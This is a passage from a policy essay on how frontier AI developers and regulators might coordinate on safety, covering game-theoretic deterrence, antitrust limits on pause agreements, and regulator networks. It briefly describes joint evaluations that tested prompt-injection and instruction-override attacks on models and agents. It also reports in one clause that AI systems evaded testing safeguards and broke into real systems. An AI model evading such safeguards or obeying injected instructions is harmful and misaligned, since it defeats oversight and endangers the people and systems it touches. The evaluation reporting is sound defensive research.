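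Let p be the chance, in one developer's estimation, that the other will adopt. Adopting is then worth 4p on average, because a lone adopter gets nothing. Holding back is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), which simplifies to 2 + p. Adopting pays when

4p ≥ 2 + p, or p ≥ 2/3.

A developer that sees a 60 percent chance of the other company adopting the standard holds back, even though it has no wish to cheat and both companies would be better off if both adopted. If credible information raises its estimate to 70 percent, it adopts without anyone having to threaten it.

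The information has to be credible. A developer that plans to hold back still gains if its rival adopts, because it gets 3 instead of 2, so it has a reason to promise more than it intends to do. An outside tester's confirmation that the safeguard is in place is more credible than an announcement, and so is a rival visibly adopting it first.

Developers become harder to reassure as the group grows. Suppose a developer has three rivals, the safeguard is worth having only if all of them adopt it, and each decides independently. The chance that all three adopt it must still be at least 2/3, so the developer must think each rival is about 87 percent likely to adopt it.

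### When each developer gains by cheating

Cooperation is harder to achieve in the prisoner's dilemma. By convention, T is the temptation to cheat while the other complies (5), R is the reward when both comply (3), P is the result when both cheat (1) and S is the payoff to a developer that complies alone (0). If the developers meet only once, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Certainty that the rival will comply increases the incentive to cheat, because cheating gains a developer 2 points if the rival complies but only 1 if the rival cheats.

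Developers compete repeatedly, however, and each can threaten to stop complying if the other cheats. Suppose both comply until one discovers that the other has cheated, after which neither ever complies again. Let d be the weight a developer gives to the next period compared with the present one. It reflects both impatience and the chance that the contest will end. Complying forever is worth R/(1 − d). Cheating brings T once and P in every later period, which is worth T + dP/(1 − d). Complying is at least as good when

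R/(1 − d) ≥ T + dP/(1 − d),

which rearranges to

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

A developer that gives the next period at least half the weight of this one has no reason to cheat. The calculation assumes that its rival finds out after a single period. If discovery takes k periods, the cheat collects T in each of them before the payoff drops to P, and the condition becomes

d^k ≥ 0.5.

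With k = 3, d must be about 0.79. With k = 6 it must be about 0.89.

How quickly an audit discovers a breach can therefore matter as much as how thorough it is. d^k is the weight a developer gives today to the period when its rival will find out, and it must be at least half. A yearly audit does little to deter a company that expects to have won or lost the market within six months. A cruder weekly check might deter it better.

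Audits also miss some breaches. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) proves the exact condition for deterring breaches when each has only a probability ψ of raising an alarm. With the payoffs used here, it is d ≥ 1/(1 + ψ). The minimum d is again 0.5 if detection is certain, but rises to 0.67 if the chance of detection is one in two and 0.8 if it is one in four. By this measure, an audit that promptly catches a quarter of breaches deters about as well as one that catches every breach after three periods.

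Dasdan assumes no false alarms, but a test of an AI model can easily suggest a breach that never happened. If the agreed response is to abandon the safeguard forever, one false alarm ends the arrangement, so real agreements need milder first responses. Dasdan also has no measured values of d or ψ for AI, so the thresholds show which quantities matter but don't predict what any company will do. Even when the condition holds, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed, because two developers that both expect cheating will go on cheating.

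### Where the threat of retaliation fails

Retaliation works because a discovered cheat gets only 1 in every later period. It fails if cheating produces a lead so decisive that the cheat still gets at least 3 per period after discovery. The cheat then gets 5 while it cheats and at least 3 afterwards, compared with 3 throughout for complying, so no amount of patience makes compliance the better choice. AI developers have a particular reason to worry about this, because a small lead could grow if AI systems designed their own successors. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines an essay in which Anthropic discusses the prospect of such systems.

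Coordination also gets harder as the number of actors grows. Dasdan takes one reason from the economist Thomas Schelling. If the private gain from cheating and the total harm it does are both fixed, a cheater among N actors bears only about 1/N of the harm it causes. Retaliation becomes less precise too, because a developer that drops its safeguard to punish one cheat also harms all the companies that complied.

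Finally, the threat works only if the developers expect the contest to continue. If both know which period will be the last, they will cheat in it, since nobody can retaliate afterwards. The threat then has no force in the period before, so they will cheat in that one too, and so on back to the first. An uncertain end weakens the threat less but still lowers d. If there is a 30 percent chance each period that the contest will end, d cannot be above 0.7. That is high enough when discovery takes one period but slightly too low when it takes two, since 0.7 squared is 0.49.

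It is hard to know whether frontier developers are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A company in an assurance game would think this way, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma could write the same sentence, since it too would like its rivals to stop. Developers' behaviour is also ambiguous. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training, and tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead thinks none could be confident that the others would follow, but a company that meant to cheat would also have carried on. Political scientists have had similar trouble classifying arms races. Dasdan recounts that Robert Jervis analysed them in 1978 as both kinds of game.

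Verification helps in both an assurance game, where it reassures institutions that the others will comply, and a prisoner's dilemma, where it detects defection early. Penalties are necessary only in the prisoner's dilemma, but a group that omits them risks being in one without a way to deter defection.

### Five mechanisms and what they require

A common text can be enough when several practices would work equally well and the parties only need to pick the same one. Schelling called an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it a focal point. The $1 billion figure in California and New York law could be a focal point for cyber harm. A focal text must be precise enough for outsiders to see who has followed it, but it does not give a developer that gains by cheating a reason to stop.

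A conditional commitment is a promise to act if others do. It removes the danger of being the lone adopter, but two companies that have each promised to follow the other can both wait forever. Somebody also has to determine whether the condition has been met. Anthropic accepts in its essay that a credible pause requires specifying what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. It would also have to include well-resourced developers in several countries, each able to check that the others had stopped. Anthropic's own statement does not go that far, because it describes only what the company expects it would do and leaves the company to judge whether its rivals' conduct is verifiable.

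Published comparison puts the results of several bodies side by side. It requires a common measure and an audience that can act on the results. The three developers' biological thresholds do not provide a common measure. Vallbé's results for courts in countries with free media suggest that the effect of comparison depends heavily on the audience. Comparison also gives companies an incentive to train their models for the published test.

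An association can make membership valuable and expel members who cheat. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, cheating a compliant partner brings an extra 2, so to deter cheating, membership must be worth more than 2 if expulsion is certain. If the association detects only half of all breaches, membership must be worth more than 4. Poland's judicial council evidently valued its membership of the European network too little to change its conduct. An association of developers could make membership more valuable by sharing incident reports or test results only with members. But the more its members need what it provides, the closer it comes to having the power that Slovakia's council held over judges.

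Insurers and customers can change the payoffs. If some customers prefer a developer with the safeguard, a lone adopter in the assurance game might get 1 instead of 0. Adopting is then worth 4p + (1 − p), which makes it worthwhile once p reaches 1/2 rather than 2/3. If the lone adopter's payoff rises to 2, adopting is never the worse choice. Insurers could have the same effect through their premiums, as they do for nuclear operators, provided they can inspect the safeguard and estimate the losses it prevents. Data on biological attacks are so scarce that a premium would largely reflect the insurer's guess.

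### Governance with many centres

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied communities that had combined several of these mechanisms. She used the term polycentric governance for arrangements in which many decision-making centres are formally independent but take account of one another. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she examined fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems whose users had made and enforced their own rules, some of them for centuries. The standard view had been that such resources needed either private owners or a central authority. Dasdan summarises the conditions for these communities' success as small groups, clear boundaries, the capacity to monitor, and graduated sanctions, which start small and grow with repeated breaches. Ostrom also stressed that the people bound by the rules should have a say in changing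 them and a cheap way to settle disputes.

One of her cases was the West Basin, a groundwater reserve near Los Angeles. Cities and companies were pumping out more water than nature replaced, and seawater was seeping in. Any pumper that cut back alone would have left more for the rest. After some of them went to court, they negotiated a conditional commitment to pump less, which would take effect only when the holders of about 80 percent of the water rights had signed. A court-appointed watermaster then monitored each user's pumping and published the figures, which let users compare themselves with one another and helped keep them to the agreement.

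The groundwater pumpers Ostrom studied wrote their own settlement, but a court could enforce it. Her cases are therefore better evidence that equals can write good rules than that they can do without a higher authority. Frontier AI meets only some of her conditions. It has few leading developers, which helps, but the group's boundary is less clear because a company outside it can catch up or release a model whose weights anyone can copy. Graduated sanctions also suit a fishery better, because one person's excess catch does limited harm. They suit AI only for breaches that are survivable the first time, such as a late report or a skipped test.

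Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin describe a more structured arrangement in *Learning from Difference* (2008), an account of EU policymaking. The member states and EU institutions agree on broad goals and ways to measure progress. National or local bodies then pursue the goals however they choose. In return, they report regularly on their results, and their peers compare those results with what others achieved by other means. Everyone then revises the goals, measures and procedures based on what they have learned, and the cycle repeats.

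Sabel and Zeitlin think the cycle works where nobody knows the best solution in advance and no party can impose its own. Both conditions hold for AI testing. Regulators could agree, for example, that no public model should give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon. Each would test for this in its own way, report what its tests caught and missed, and help revise the goal as models changed. Because the regulators use different methods, one may catch a danger that another misses, and full harmonisation would reduce that protection.

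The weakness of this approach is that a member can write its reports and change nothing. Sabel and Zeitlin's answer is a penalty default, a rule the parties dislike so much that they would rather cooperate than have it applied to them. For example, a regulator might announce that unless developers agree on a testing method, each must wait six months before a release. This remedy also depends on authority in the background, because someone must have the power to impose the default.

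### Competition law

Antitrust law restricts what developers can agree on, an obstacle that Ostrom's herders and pumpers mostly did not face. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn some kinds "per se", without considering any justification, including agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output.

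In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) thinks that developers are unlikely to raise serious concerns under competition law by testing each other's models, sharing incident reports or jointly building models for safety research. The legal risk grows when cooperation involves commercial decisions. Two developers could not safely agree on a minimum price for their safest models, even to fund more research, or agree that one would serve businesses and the other consumers. Exchanging release dates or pricing plans is risky even without a formal agreement, because it makes it easier for companies to stop competing.

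An agreement to pause development is the hardest case because it restricts output by design. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then pause similar work until the danger has been investigated and safety thresholds have been met. The legal risk depends on how the developers commit to pausing.

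| Design | Commitment | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | None; each developer decides alone, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract to pause when any party's model fails | High; a court may condemn it per se |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, whose findings trigger every pause | Lower, with an arguable case for the rule of reason |
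| Legal requirement | Obedience to a statute or regulation | None |

Felstead later pointed out that the features that make a pause effective, which are commitment, notification, verification and penalties for defection, also prove that competitors made an agreement and what its terms were. A voluntary pause is the safest design a group of developers can choose without new legislation, but it could work only in an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, the developers would need the features that expose them to a lawsuit.

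Safety is a weak defence once a court has found that an agreement restrains competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead sees some room to argue that AI is different, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mainly on people who had bought nothing. A company's lawyers would still have to weigh the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' actual loss.

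It is hard to tell how far antitrust law deters cooperation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) reports that the director of the Frontier Model Forum testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from discussing how to counter distillation, in which one company trains a model on the outputs of another's. This is fairly direct evidence, but it comes from the industry, and a company that prefers not to help its rivals can cite legal risk as an excuse. The article acknowledges that commercial and personal rivalries may also play a part. Some cooperation has gone ahead, as in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models.

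On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of their products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents. Dario Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Sam Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. These are allegations, but they show how plaintiffs can use a public offer of conditional cooperation as evidence of a conspiracy.

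### Reform, and the case for leaving the law alone

Felstead proposes changes to legislation and to official guidance. Congress could extend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already guarantees that joint research under contract is judged under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. The Act does not cover restrictions on output, so he suggests an exception for safety pauses that are transparent, limited in time and open to review. Congress could also copy the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaching antitrust law.

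Guidance would be quicker. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. The American Action Forum notes that the agencies opened an inquiry into replacing them in February 2026. Felstead would like new guidelines to explicitly protect safety research. Developers can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether it currently intends to sue over a proposed arrangement. Neither new guidelines nor a review letter would bind private plaintiffs, such as the four consumers who sued in September.

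In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would protect the exchange of information about listed dangers, including AI help with weapons of mass destruction and the loss of human control over AI. It would also protect agreements to delay or limit the development or release of AI, provided the companies first notify the Justice Department in writing. A company claiming the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to reduce those dangers. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an arrangement if the company failed to prove this, or if the arrangement was likely to increase the dangers overall.

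The Just Security article calls abuse of these protections highly unlikely. Its writers helped develop the proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which supports the bill. The bill's text also leaves gaps. Companies would have to give notice of a delay but would not need approval, and there is no fixed time limit. The Justice Department would have to keep the notices from the public, so customers and smaller rivals might never learn the terms. The bill expressly bars companies from using the exemption for price-fixing, market division or boycotts, but this bar covers exchanges of information, not coordinated delays. For those delays, the only protection is the test of exclusive purpose.

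Officials and outside critics have been wary of any antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek one while lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects the views of unnamed competition experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber is a business lobby and gives no count of the replies, so the collection is not a reliable measure of expert opinion.

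That history is a good reason for competition law to stay involved. Established developers could agree on a safeguard that only large companies can afford, or pause just as a smaller rival was about to overtake them. Customers would pay more or wait longer, and the public would find it hard to tell whether the danger was real, because the companies that gain from the pause would also hold most of the evidence. Competition also keeps developers' judgements separate. If they all stop and restart on one auditor's finding, an error by that auditor affects them all. Felstead himself opposes any general exemption for AI companies and wants conditions that would keep a safety agreement from becoming cover for ordinary collusion.

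A statute requiring developers to stop at a specified threshold would remove most of the legal difficulty, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. The plaintiffs in the September lawsuit object that the companies made the arrangement among themselves. They say they do not object to AI companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

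## Networks of national regulators

A regulator that orders a company to stop avoids the antitrust problem, but its order applies only in its jurisdiction. Bank failures, reactor accidents and personal data cross borders, so regulators in all three fields have built networks to keep their rules consistent. Each member still answers to its own legislature and courts, so it cannot always do what its colleagues abroad would like.

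### Bank supervisors and published grades

The central bank governors of the leading economies set up the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision at the end of 1974, after the collapse of Herstatt, a German bank, left foreign banks unpaid. The committee has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions. It has no supranational authority under its charter, and its decisions have no legal force. Members agree on standards by consensus, consult the public on drafts, and then commit to putting the final versions into domestic law by a set date. The best-known standard sets how much of their own capital banks must hold against their assets, with riskier assets requiring more.

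Since 2012 the Committee has checked whether members keep these commitments. The jurisdiction under review first assesses itself. Experts from other members then compare its rules with the Basel text, provision by provision, and estimate how far each deviation would change its banks' capital ratios. They grade each part of the rules, and the whole, as compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. The Committee publishes the report with the jurisdiction's reply, but it cannot impose a fine.

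Several authorities avoided worse grades by amending their rules while the assessors were still working. By the end of 2016 the programme had covered the capital rules of every member, and only the European Union's were graded below the top two levels. The report on the EU, from December 2014, found eight of fourteen parts compliant but gave the lowest grade to the rules on counterparty risk. EU law exempted banks from holding capital against certain losses on derivatives traded with governments, pension funds and non-financial companies. The EU's legislators had deliberately chosen this exemption, and they kept it when they revised the law in 2024.

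Banks applying the same rules also measured risk differently. In a study the Committee published in 2013, 32 large banks assessed the same hypothetical loans with their own risk models. The choice of model could raise or lower a reported capital ratio of 10 percent by as much as two percentage points, although the effect was within one point for most banks.

Large markets can also press other countries to adopt a standard, as published grades do. In January 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on a common capital standard, and the prospect that they would apply it to foreign banks in their markets helped to bring Japan and others into the first Basel accord the following year. This pressure weakens when a large market is late to adopt a standard itself. Members were due to apply the Basel Committee's 2017 reforms by January 2023, after a year's delay for the pandemic, but American regulators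 did not propose their version until July 2023. The EU then twice postponed its own rules on trading risk, eventually to 2027, saying that it did not want its banks to face stricter requirements than their American competitors. Doubt about whether others would act may have been the real reason or an excuse, as with the AI developers who did not pause in 2023.

### Nuclear regulators and reference levels

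The heads of western Europe's nuclear regulators founded the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) in 1999. Its main instrument is a list of reference levels, short requirements that every member agrees to put into its national rules. One requires the operator to review the whole plant's safety at least every ten years. The first full set, published in 2006, contained nearly 300 levels. WENRA revised them in 2014 in response to the Fukushima accident, and again in 2020.

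Each regulator graded itself twice on every level, once for what its national rules required and once for what its plants did. An A meant the country met the level, a B meant it differed in a way it could justify on safety grounds, and a C meant it differed and should change. Regulators from other countries then examined the grades and the evidence behind them. Members drew up national plans to remove the Cs, with a target date of 2010.

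The comparison found more gaps in the rules than in the plants, because operators were often doing things that no regulation required. An operator can drop a voluntary practice when money is short, so the members began writing the missing requirements, though not all of them finished by 2010. The grades measure the adoption of rules rather than safety, since serious accidents are too rare to show whether the reference levels prevented any.

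WENRA's promises have no legal force, but they matter because the people who make them run the bodies that license reactors and can make a promise a condition of operating one. After Fukushima, WENRA drafted the specification for "stress tests" of how plants would cope with extreme events, and national regulators reviewed one another's results across 17 countries. A 2014 EU directive then adopted a safety objective modelled on WENRA's work for new reactors, and required member states to hold a joint peer review on a chosen topic at least every six years.

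### Data protection authorities and binding decisions

The 1995 directive at issue in *Commission v Germany* created a working party of national data protection authorities. The working party could issue opinions but could not settle disputes between its members, so two authorities could interpret the same rule differently and each keep applying its own interpretation. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, replaced the working party with the European Data Protection Board. The Board has the same kind of members, but can make decisions that bind them.

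In a cross-border case, the authority in the country where the company has its main European base takes the lead. For Meta that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. In August 2020 the Commission opened an inquiry into Facebook's transfers of Europeans' data to the United States. In July 2022 it sent its draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which had four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned" objection. The draft ordered Meta to suspend the transfers but did not fine it. Four of the 47 authorities objected because they wanted a fine, and some of the four also wanted an order covering the data already sent.

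The Irish authority could not agree with the objectors, and in January 2023 it referred the dispute to the Board. The Board decides such disputes by a two-thirds majority, or by a simple majority if it misses its deadline. In April it sided with the objectors. The following month the Irish authority ended its 33-month inquiry by fining Meta €1.2 billion, though it made clear that it had thought a fine unnecessary.

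The Irish authority kept the investigation, but its peers jointly decided what it had to conclude about the penalty. The argument for allowing this is that a company chooses where to put its headquarters, so without a common decision one lenient authority could set the level of protection for the whole continent. Unlike the Croatian judges' meeting, the Board may rule only on objections that authorities have raised, must give reasons, and can have its decisions reviewed by courts.

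In December 2022 the Board told the Irish authority to open new investigations into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The authority sued, arguing that the Board had no power to direct an independent regulator's inquiries. The EU's General Court dismissed the case in January 2025.

The Board used its power to settle disputes nine times between November 2020 and August 2023, a small share of all cross-border cases. That power did little to reduce delays, because the Board cannot rule on a draft that the lead authority has not yet written. A regulation adopted in 2025 addresses this earlier stage by setting common conditions for accepting a complaint, requiring the lead authority to send its peers an early summary of the key issues, and giving complainants and companies clearer rights to be heard. Investigations should normally take no more than 15 months, with up to 12 more for complex cases.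 The new rules apply from April 2027, so nobody yet knows whether authorities will meet the deadlines.

### The network of AI institutes

Government AI institutes formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. At its launch, the network described its members as "technical organisations" that would help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest solutions (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Earlier that year, Kristina Fort had proposed that the institutes take a larger role by using their expertise and government backing to shape international safety standards. She set out three possible groupings: the countries that had signed a declaration at the Seoul summit, those countries plus China, and a group open to all countries.

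The network narrowed its focus in December 2025, when it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" from its name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's evolving priorities and announces that the UK will coordinate the network. The ten members, which do not include China, are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

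### Three joint tests

The network's most substantial work has been a series of joint tests, mainly to check whether its members could measure the same thing in the same way. In the first test, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each ran the same public benchmarks on one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The table gives the scores from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

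| Institute | School mathematics (% correct) | Reading comprehension (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The gap in mathematics arose because the institutes had set different limits on the length of the model's answers and their software extracted the final answer in different ways. They found this by sharing code and reading the transcripts together, and correcting it brought all three scores within two points of each other. The gap in reading comprehension came from a difference in method. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had refined its instructions, while the other two had used only basic ones. A regulator could defend either choice, depending on whether it wanted to know what the model does in ordinary use or what a determined user could get out of it.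 If the safety threshold had been 80, however, the same model would have crossed it in Washington but not in London.

Singapore led the second test, which compared safeguards in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes gave two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The prompts concerned violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions. A third model classified each answer as acceptable or unacceptable, and human speakers of the language checked the classifications.

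Humans and the AI judge disagreed on more than 5 percent of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9 percent in Japanese. Most often, the model gave a warning followed by the harmful information, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning. Some disagreements were unrelated to the models. Canada's institute, which handled Cantonese, pointed out that a prompt meant to test copyright violation used *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. Better software will not remove this kind of disagreement, because an answer that breaks the law in one member's country may be harmless in another's.

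The third test moved from chatbots to agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the test's two strands. In the first, again led by Singapore, two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks openly asked for fraud or private data. Others were innocent but contained a hidden malicious instruction, or left out information the agent needed to act safely. Pass rates ranged from about 33 to 57 percent for one model and from 14 to 35 percent for the other.

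Those figures reflect incompetence as well as danger, because on innocent tasks a refusal or a failure to operate the tools counted as a fail. The AI judges were also less reliable than before. One disagreed with the human annotators on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 percent. The judges classified one request to move money out of stolen accounts as innocent. The human annotators also sometimes disagreed with each other, for instance on whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it.

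Britain led the second strand, on cyberattacks. The British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office ran two models on two sets of hacking exercises, then varied the settings one at a time. The choice of exercises mattered far more than any setting. Most settings made little difference, except temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Seah and colleagues found that raising it worsened Model E's results and didn't affect Model F's. UK AISI, the British institute, swaps the two models in its summary, *International joint testing exercise*. The error is minor, but it would mislead anyone who used the summary to set up a later test.

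### What the network can and cannot do

The tests have led to shared guidance. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announces a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated evaluations. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul as they completed their first full guidance document, for outside evaluators. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers how to define a test's purpose, keep results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities, and record and check a run. This shared rule is undemanding, since it concerns how to measure and leaves each government to decide how much danger is acceptable.

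The network has no counterpart to Basel's grades. Its members test models together but do not report on whether each member follows the common guidance. The joint tests also put little pressure on developers. The second exercise named its two models but did not reveal which scores belonged to which, and the third did not name its models at all. Both reports stress that their aim was to improve methods. Anonymity probably made it easier for nine governments to take part, but it also means that customers and legislators cannot act on the results.

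American participation has become uncertain. The United States helped to lead the first test, but Vij and colleagues and Seah and colleagues do not list it among the participants in the second and third, although the third used a version of hacking exercises that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had prepared. In November 2026, NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* described the American centre as having no permanent leader and no longer publishing reports. The network has no published condition of membership like the one the European judicial councils applied to Poland, so it has no agreed way to respond if a member loses its independence. Suspending the United States, home to most of the leading developers, would in any case hurt the other members more than it would hurt the Americans.

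### The joint statement of September 2026

National leaders have since asked for more than common measurement. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) contains a joint statement published on 21 September 2026, after AI systems got around testing safeguards and broke into real systems. The signatories call on companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses an agreed threshold.

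By the next day, leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission had signed (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, but not the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India. Most of the companies the statement addresses are American or Chinese, so the two governments best placed to make the testing mandatory had not signed. The statement is not binding, and it does not specify who would compel the companies to test.

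On 9 November, Britain, France and Japan did sign a later text, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), along with six other countries and nine companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. It commits the signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. It also recognises a role for the network of institutes in making methods and results more comparable. Its wording on new institutions is more cautious, referring only to exploring whether a cooperation mechanism on incidents would help. The United States and China are again not among the signatories, which include only four of the network's ten members.

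### What made peer pressure work

Peer pressure worked best where the common text was precise enough for an outsider to grade compliance with it. Basel's assessors could say which provision of EU law fell short and by roughly how much, and WENRA's members had to cite the regulation that justified any A they gave themselves. The AI institutes could copy this with little effort. Each could grade itself against the July guidance, have two others check the grades, and publish them. The grades would cover matters such as whether the institute recorded its settings and ran a test more than once, but not its judgement of any model.

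A bad grade also has to matter to someone outside the network. Banks care what investors and foreign supervisors think of their rules, and nuclear regulators knew that EU legislation might follow if voluntary work failed. Even so, neither network could make a large member reverse a firm decision, as the EU's derivatives exemption shows. Europe's data protection authorities solved this problem only because legislators gave their Board the power to outvote any one of them. Those authorities already shared a legislature and a court that could impose such an arrangement, and the AI institutes share neither.

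The members of all three established networks also already had the power to give orders at home. A bank supervisor can turn a Basel standard into a binding rule or get its legislature to do so, a nuclear regulator can withhold a licence, and a data protection authority can impose fines. Three cases cannot prove that such powers are necessary, but in none of them did a network change companies' conduct without members that had them. Apart from the EU's AI Office, most of the AI institutes have no such powers to rely on. Even if they agreed on every method, a developer in most of their countries could still release a model whatever the result.

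## Industries that regulate themselves

Companies can also police one another without waiting for a government to act. A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members, often under a government agency's supervision. Three American examples come up repeatedly in arguments about AI. Nuclear operators inspect each other's plants, chemical companies promised to follow a common code, and stockbrokers must by law belong to a private regulator.

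### Nuclear operators and their inspectors

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated the accident recommended stricter federal rules, but also told the industry to set and police its own standards. That December, plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it ever since, according to INPO's own account in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator.

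INPO has 22 members, about 375 staff and a budget of around $110 million. Members pay dues according to how many sites and reactors they own, and their chief executives sit on its board. With the operators' help, INPO writes standards that often go beyond federal rules. When it sees a dangerous trend, it can issue recommendations that every member must act on.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered INPO as a model for oil companies and described how its inspections worked around 2010. A team of about 20 people visited each site every two years. A third of them were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other operators for that one inspection. They studied the plant's data for two weeks, then spent two weeks on site, where they also watched staff handle simulated emergencies.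 Since 2021, INPO has alternated full reviews with smaller visits, which need only four people if a plant is doing well.

INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the grades from the public, but once a year its president reads them out to the operators' chief executives in a closed meeting. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain why on the spot. A 5 leads to a shutdown, though no plant had received a 5 since the late 1980s. At the dinner afterwards, INPO names and congratulates only the plants with a 1.

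The grades also affect what operators pay for insurance. Operators jointly own Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which insures their plants against damage and lost production and charges less for sites with good grades. An operator that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight. None had tried by the time of the Deepwater Horizon commission's report, and the commission expected the insurer's board to quickly discuss withdrawing cover from any that did.

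The NRC inspects plants itself and can close them. If INPO finds a breach of federal rules, it tells the operator to report it to the NRC, and makes sure the NRC is informed if the operator does not. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined whether the NRC had come to rely on its private counterpart. It found no evidence that the NRC used INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, although the NRC had sometimes not issued a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry.

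The two bodies' most famous joint case began in December 1984, when INPO's inspectors started reporting serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including staff asleep at work. INPO found the operator's response inadequate, so it sent more inspectors and sharper letters. It had been pressing the company for more than two years when the NRC ordered the plant to shut in 1987. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the operator's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. The Deepwater Horizon commission treats this as the moment when INPO earned its authority, although the order to shut the plant came from the NRC.

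### Why operators watch each other

*Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's 1994 study of nuclear safety after Three Mile Island, gives the standard explanation of INPO. Before the accident, each utility had largely kept to itself. Afterwards, the operators understood that a mistake at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them, so every company had a stake in how the weakest operator ran its plants. Federal liability law also ties them together financially, because every other reactor operator must contribute if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers. Most utilities also served separate regions, so they could help a struggling plant without strengthening a competitor.

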